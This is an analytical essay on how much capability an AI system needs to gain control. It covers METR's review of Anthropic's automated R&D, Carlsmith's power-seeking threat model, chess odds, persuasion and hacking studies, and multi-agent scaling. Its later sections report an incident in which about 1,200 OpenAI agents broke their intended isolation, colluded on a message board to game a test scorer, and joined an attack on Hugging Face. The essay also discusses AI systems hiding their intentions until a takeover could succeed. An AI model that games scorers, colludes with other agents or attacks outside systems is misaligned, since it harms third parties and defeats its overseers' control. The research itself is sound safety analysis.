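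One researcher said AI can change which experiments staff choose as well as how fast they do them. Staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and they now try many more of them. This helps only if there are enough chips to run the extra experiments and enough of the ideas are good.

METR looked for such shortages and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also declined a small number of METR's requests for data.

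Even if METR is right, its finding covers only one company and one year, and the index consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress on open-ended work may be slower. METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low, including that AI may take over more of the research. METR heard that AI has so far sped up research mainly by assisting people, though there are signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

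Outsiders have few means of checking any of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that it makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This reason for secrecy is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares.

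Public evidence is more mixed. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. Two months later, METR published its findings on Anthropic's unreleased models. The two results could both be true if models improved quickly on tasks with clear answers and slowly on real research. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's conclusion against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the data convinced him.

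Anthropic had already set a warning line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its public August report, the company said it had not reached that factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said in the private version that it plausibly had, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the line. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measurement alone could hardly settle whether the company had reached two. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the line and is evaluating the implications.

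The rate of progress may double once and then hold steady, in which case the next two years would bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If faster research also keeps speeding up research, each step takes less time than the last. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years' worth of progress takes six months, then three months, then six weeks, which adds up to six years' worth in ten and a half months. Like Yudkowsky's speed explosion, this sequence would reach infinite progress if it never stopped, in this case within a year, so some barrier has to stop it. Lloyd's limit would do so eventually, but a shortage of chips could do so after the first step.

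## How much capability it takes to gain control

If a chip shortage halts AI progress after one step, people are safe only if that step leaves every system below the threshold for gaining control. Nobody has measured this threshold. It depends on the system's abilities and starting resources, its opponents' abilities and equipment, and how much time each side has.

### The abilities that bring power

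Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. This is a lower standard than superintelligence because a system doesn't have to excel at all of the tasks.

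Carlsmith deliberately leans towards treating these properties as a necessary condition, which a dangerous system would have to meet, and accepts that some systems that meet it may threaten nobody. He has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists. For example, if the threshold were "better at hacking than any human", a system that met it could still fail to take control because the computers it needs aren't connected to any network, and a system that fell short could succeed because its owner gave it the passwords.

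Getting power also takes more than ability. Carlsmith lists what a system might need, including secrecy, computing power, money, and either human workers or machinery that runs without them. Each is hard to get. A chip factory, for example, costs billions of dollars and is difficult to hide. He adds that a system that far outperforms the best individuals can still lose to the best organisations with the best technology.

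### A threshold that moves

Carlsmith argues that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on the system's absolute capability and the strength of the opposition. A system's skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of its time, and he, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects future defenders to have AI tools. A system that could have taken control of the world in 2021 might therefore fail to do so when it is actually built.

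Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express this as a gap:

*G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control)

*C*(AI) stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and *C*(control) for people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. Suppose that *C*(AI) rises from 10 to 30 on some scale while *C*(control) rises from 50 to 60. The gap, *C*(AI) − *C*(control), goes from −40 to −30, so AI is catching up, but control is still ahead. A cap of 40 on *C*(AI) would have been reasonable at the start and needlessly strict later. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can yet calculate this gap for real systems.

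The capability needed to gain control can also fall. Carlsmith points out that a system could take over automated factories, vehicles and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers. As companies and armies automate, a system may need fewer human helpers and less skill at persuading them.

Faster progress also lowers the capability needed to gain control, because it gives defenders less time to learn from early failures. It also makes a lead of a few months a greater advantage, as in Bostrom's race between two projects.

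### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is a rare case in which people have measured how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. The stronger player gives "odds" by starting without one or more pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, played against the program Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of about 3550, far above any human's. With equal pieces, titotal's calculated chance of winning a game was one in 1.3 million. Without its queen, the most powerful piece, Stockfish won only one game in ten. It won about half the games without both bishops and nearly all of them without one rook.

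Nobody designed Stockfish to play from behind, however. Volunteers have adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to do so. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the adapted programs, writes that a human needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even in blitz when Leela starts without its queen. That is roughly a thousand rating points above titotal. Part of the difference is due to blitz, which gives each player only a few minutes. But an estimate based on Stockfish of how much skill can make up for a missing queen would still have been too low for a better-adapted program.

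These are some of Leela's results at different odds. In bullet chess, players have even less time than in blitz, while classical games last for hours.

| Leela starts without | Human opponent | Pace | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | Blitz | 8.5 to 0.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 to 2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3 to 4, with one game left |
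| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen, while the human gives up a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14 to 20 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet | Match drawn |

Kaufman reports the Nakamura results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) gives the score against Benjamin and the result against Caruana, one of the world's best players.

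The program's skill made up for much of its material disadvantage in the queen-for-knight games. Masters and grandmasters played it more than 400 times, with three minutes each plus one second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, outscored the program.

At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the classical games, where the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and Leela still played at blitz speed. The extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans, or a roughly 30-fold improvement in their odds. Even so, every human who won a classical game played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by a chess program.

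The defenders' skill matters just as much. Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2600 would break even against Leela at classical speed if Leela started without a knight. By the usual rating formula, Leela should score about 76% with the same handicap against a player rated 2400, and 24% against one rated 2800. Resources are also worth more to people who know how to use them. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, puts the value of an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for an international master and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old.

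titotal concludes that some imbalance in resources is always too great for intelligence to overcome, but accepts that the experiment says very little about what a "queen" would be in a conflict with AI. Some differences between chess and the world favour people. Humanity's initial advantage could be much larger than a queen, since people control the armies and the electricity that an AI runs on. The human players also weren't allowed to consult a chess program, while real defenders could use AI. And Leela's odds programs had played over a million games by December 2025, whereas no system gets to practise taking over the world.

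Other differences between chess and the real world favour the AI. Chess players can see the whole board and know that the game has started, but in the world a system might hide its intentions until it had gathered resources. One reader of titotal's essay expects a superintelligence to do that. A guard can also change sides, unlike a chess piece. Chess players take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster still gets only one move per turn. Outside chess, it could act many times before people responded, or run many copies of itself, as Karnofsky imagines.

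### Persuading people and breaking into networks

Researchers have begun to measure effects outside games for the abilities on Carlsmith's list. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. In the first two experiments, AI moved ratings about 14 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters, even though the debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

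The advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A company worried about an AI manipulating its staff could therefore weaken the AI's influence by limiting how much it may write, without making the model less capable.

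In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The effects of the policy conversations also faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

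If a system only needs an employee to open a door once, it matters little that the effect fades, but fading would make lasting political influence harder. The experiments also didn't ask anyone to risk as much as they would by betraying an employer. Participants were paid to talk, whereas a guard can refuse to.

Hacking is more directly connected to escape. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% for the early version and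 26% to 88% for the later one, so the apparent improvement may be partly luck.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as saying that it explicitly directed the model to attack, gave it network access and observed it against vulnerable networks. Over the attack's 32 steps, small changes in the defence could matter greatly. Suppose a system completes the attack 60% of the time, and the owners then hire guards who have a 5% chance of stopping it at each step. It would get past the guards at every step only about 19% of the time, so its overall success rate would fall to about 12%. If the guards had a 1% chance at each step, the rate would be about 43%.

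### Releasing software and working in a laboratory

Much of the gain can be lost when work passes from a machine to people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub. They had data on when developers used AI tools and compared changes in the output of matched developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes ("commits") by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

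Finished software increased much less. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. They attribute the pattern to the work people still have to do between writing code and releasing it.

They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero neither can replace the other at all. In the standard formula with this elasticity, if both kinds of effort start with equal weight, output is

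*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. If *A* grows to 2.8 times its starting level and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and the formula stops applying once AI can do the human part as well.

Physical work adds further difficulties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

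Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

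The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, errors that novices may not have been able to recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Experts might have got more out of the same models, and newer models or software built around them might help novices more.

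The four studies support large effects where the work is digital and feedback is quick, and smaller or unproven effects where it depends on physical skill or on other people. Part of this difference may come from the age of the models and how they were used. The novices in the laboratory used models from mid-2025, which could only advise them, and they often didn't know what to ask. The network tests used a much stronger model from 2026 that acted by itself. A laboratory trial with current models could show a smaller difference.

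### From separate results to a threshold

None of the four studies measured whether a system could gain lasting power over people who were trying to stop it. Each tested one ability in one setting, and a takeover would probably require several abilities. Suppose a plan has four stages, with a 60% chance of breaking into a network, a 50% chance of persuading an employee to help, a 50% chance of staying hidden for a month and a 10% chance of getting the necessary equipment built. If the stages are independent, the plan has a 1.5% chance of success.

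But a system could look for a plan that avoids the weakest stage, for example by renting equipment that already exists. If renting always worked, the chance would then be 15%. The result depends far more on which plans are available than on small changes in any one ability, and no experiment can reveal all of them. Stages can also depend on each other. A system that has broken into the network may be able to read the guards' messages, which would help it stay hidden.

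Kaufman could estimate break-even points in chess because his programs played many games against many opponents under fixed rules. A comparable study of AI would need defenders who could respond, improve their tools and change the rules between rounds. Researchers could run such a study on a single company network, but hardly on a whole society.

Failed attempts to gain control in the real world would provide better evidence, and people could use them to strengthen their defences. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people will contain a series of increasingly serious failures and respond with recalls, new laws and international agreements. He also warns that more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts people would detect and stop, so such a system might wait until it expected to succeed. A long period without incidents could therefore mean that systems are still far below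 the threshold, or that some of them can tell they are below it and are waiting.

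## Whether a group of agents can do more than its members

Several AI systems that are each too weak to gain control might manage it together, so a limit measured on one system is reassuring only if it also holds for a group. Physical limits apply to any number of computers, and no group of programs can solve the halting problem. But a group may pass a test that a single agent failed if that agent was unlucky, ran out of time or lacked a skill that another agent has. Adding copies of an agent doesn't help, however, if the task needs an idea that none of them can produce.

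### More attempts

Suppose a model solves 5% of the tasks in a test. If it has a 5% chance at every task, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 copies working independently will solve any given task. But a model could get the same score by having a 25% chance at a fifth of the tasks and no chance at the others. In that case, no number of copies can solve more than 20% of the tasks.

| Copies | 5% chance at every task | 25% chance at a fifth of the tasks, none at the rest |
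|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 20% |

An evaluator who tries each task once will see a score of about 5% in both cases. Repeating every task would distinguish the two cases, though repeated failures never prove that the chance of success is exactly zero. Real models probably fall between the two, as GPT-5 did on METR's longer tasks.

The figures in the table also hold only if somebody can recognise a correct answer. If a user has to pick one of 50 answers at random, the chance of picking a correct one is still 5%. An imperfect checker helps only up to a point. If it accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, only about 34% of the answers it accepts will be correct, however many copies run.

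Without a checker, the copies can vote. If three independent copies each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and more voters would lower that figure further.

### Dividing the work

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) distinguishes running more agents in parallel from giving them different roles. Parallel work saves time when a task has separate parts, such as reading 300 contracts. Different roles help most when the agents have different skills. If one model can read handwriting and another can write software, together they can build a searchable archive of old letters that neither could build alone. Calling one copy of a model the accountant and another the lawyer may focus each on its part of the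 job, but it doesn't give either one new skills.

Agents can also check each other's work. Suppose ten agents each do one step of a task and pass the result on. If each step has a 5% chance of an error that ruins the result, the group succeeds about 60% of the time. A reviewer that catches and corrects half of the errors raises that to about 78%. A second copy of the same model may catch fewer, since it may share the blind spot that caused the mistake.

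Agents working as a group have to communicate. A single agent has one continuous record of what it has seen and done, while agents in a group have to summarise their findings for each other, and summaries leave things out. The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents that all talk to each other need 45 connections, and 1,200 would need about 720,000.

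### Teams with the same budget as one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured these gains and drawbacks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets equal. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

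In the simplest team, three copies worked separately and a program joined their answers together without comparing them. Another design had a coordinator that assigned work to three agents and checked the results. The researchers also tried three agents debating as equals, and a hybrid that added direct messages between agents to the coordinator's team. These are the average success rates for a single agent and two of the teams:

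| Tasks | One agent | Three separate copies | Coordinator and three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little. The differences between teams and a single agent were much larger in finance and Minecraft. The coordinator's team did 81% better than one agent at financial analysis, while every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent at Minecraft planning.

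The agents' records show why. In a financial task, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In a Minecraft task, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe and putting six blocks on the crafting grid. The team needed only one agent's work for this, but it also had a second agent research the recipe and a third check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

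Teams also used up their token budgets on messages between agents. A single agent took about 7 turns per task on average, the coordinator's team about 28 and the hybrid team about 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. The average budget was 4,800 tokens per task, which gives a single agent about 670 tokens per turn. A team of ten would have about 30 per turn, enough for a sentence or two.

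Checking did reduce mistakes. The coordinator's team left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for the separate copies. The paper also reports that separate copies amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of the extra work that errors cause. The failure rate itself rose from 53% for one agent to 63% for the separate copies, or about 1.2 times.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. A stronger agent plausibly leaves less room for improvement, but the evidence for that exact figure is weak. All 260 results come from the same six benchmarks, and when the researchers account for this, the term for the effect in their statistical model is no longer significant (p = 0.105).

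They also tested three newer models on web research:

| Model | One agent | Three separate copies | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% |

The model that scored best on its own gained the least from working in a team, as the researchers expected. But with each of the two Gemini models, separate copies did slightly better than a single agent, although they had done badly at web research with the older models. The hybrid team also wasn't the best for any of the three models, though the formula had predicted it would be best for all of them. A rule based on one generation of models may therefore fail for the next.

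Adding agents to a team can also create more work than it saves. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build applications, found that the number of tokens each agent used fell until the team had about eight members, then rose as coordination came to dominate token use. Token counts measure the resources used, however, and a team of 50 might still finish a task that a team of eight could not.

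Kim and colleagues gave each design an equal computing budget. This makes the comparison fair, but an upper estimate has to cover what a group could do when each new agent brings its own budget. Most of the comparisons used teams of three, and none used more than nine agents, so the experiment can't show what happens with a thousand.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 provided some evidence about groups of that size. The company launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. While doing so, they noticed other agents and set up a shared message board.

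*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk is Cotra's colleague at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

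The group organised itself quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, the board's founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and gave its notes to that agent. This successor began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

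The agents also invented rules. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, because the common message list had become too long, and this time the practice spread. Agents could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to leave it alone or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

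Coordination often failed anyway. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its files after it had told everyone to stop. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as with the 40-second veto. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and in collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by fixing prices. The ExploitGym agents' cooperation was collusion in a broader sense, since they weren't competitors but OpenAI's test depended on their working separately. Miscoordination and conflict make a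 group less capable than its size suggests, while collusion can make it more capable than its overseers planned for.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and ran under reduced safeguards. The investigators estimate that this model accounted for about 95% of the participating agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 5%. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

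The outside account has its own weaknesses. Three people had six days at OpenAI to study over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They warn that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

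### What a test of one agent would have missed

When an agent on the board made a breakthrough in the attack, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents switched to building on it. Sharing discoveries this way can make a group much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan needs two discoveries in sequence, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a 1 in 40,000 chance of making both. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them makes both is under 2%. If the whole group can use the first discovery as soon as one agent makes it, the chance of getting both is about 94%.

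A single agent with time for all 700 attempts at each discovery could do as well as the group if it kept its results, so in this example the group is only faster. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

Their best examples are experiments in which an agent risked its own task for the others. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't use what it might learn from the scoring. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after they themselves had stopped. Some agents pressed others with little remaining budget to volunteer. A lone agent can't do this, however capable it is, because no other agent remains to use the result. A harness that restarted an agent with its old notes might remove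 that obstacle, so evaluators should try that as well as testing groups.

The investigators caution that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period under study, and that it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. The agents also all believed that the scorer would check *how* they had found their answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting answers they had worked out early on. A single agent that took this obvious approach would therefore have outscored the whole group.

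A test of one agent would also have missed a change in propensity. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. An agent tested alone has no peers to help and gets no requests from them. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training some models to cooperate with other agents may have contributed.

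Hammond and colleagues had warned the year before that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They recommend testing groups for dangerous capabilities, including ones that no member has, and checking whether results from simulations match what happens in real use. Such tests would be expensive, since analysing the July incident alone used about $400,000 worth of computing. A test with ten agents also might not reveal what 1,000 would do.

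### When many agents count as one system

Kim and colleagues define an agent system as a set of agents with a shared environment, a pattern of communication and a rule for combining their work. A single agent is the smallest such set. Under this definition, one can measure a group's capability in the same way as an individual's, but someone must still decide which agents belong to the group. Shared weights, shared goals and communication are reasons to count agents together, but they matter for different purposes.

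Shared weights make a group easier to predict. Copies of one model have the same skills and many of the same blind spots, so testing one copy provides information about each of the others. But copies that answer unrelated customers' questions and never exchange information are not a group, even though they share weights.

Communication and shared goals matter more for what a group can achieve. In the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, several different models produce one report, so an evaluator should judge them together even if they share no weights. Their goals don't have to match completely. The ExploitGym agents had separate tasks but were all trying to fool the same scorer. A reader's comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the online version of the report, quotes a case in which one agent refused to join because it judged the attack malicious.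 That agent was, for practical purposes, outside the group, although it had access to the same board.

Membership can therefore change within hours and depends on what agents actually do. In OpenAI's plan for the test, each agent was a separate system, so an evaluator who relied on the plan would have drawn the system boundary in the wrong place. A more cautious rule is to count agents as one system if they *could* communicate and have something to gain from it, unless someone has shown that the separation between them works.

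This creates a problem for caps on individual models. A model's log-perplexity and a time horizon measured on one agent both stay the same however many agents the owner runs. A developer could therefore keep every model below the cap and still run a group with capabilities the cap was meant to prevent, which is what worries Karnofsky.

Lowering the cap on each model would be a clumsy solution. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the chance that any of 1,200 agents completes some dangerous task below 5%. Even if the agents work independently, each agent's chance must stay below about 0.004%. An evaluator testing one agent at a time would need about 70,000 failures in a row to show this. If the agents can share discoveries, the calculation no longer applies and their combined chance could be much higher.

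Regulators could instead limit the number of copies, their total computing budget or their ability to communicate, and require tests of the largest group a developer plans to run. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists stronger network protections and more oversight of the whole system among the company's planned changes. These measures work best when one company runs all the agents, but agents from different companies can meet on the public internet, where no single developer could count them, test them together or switch them all off.
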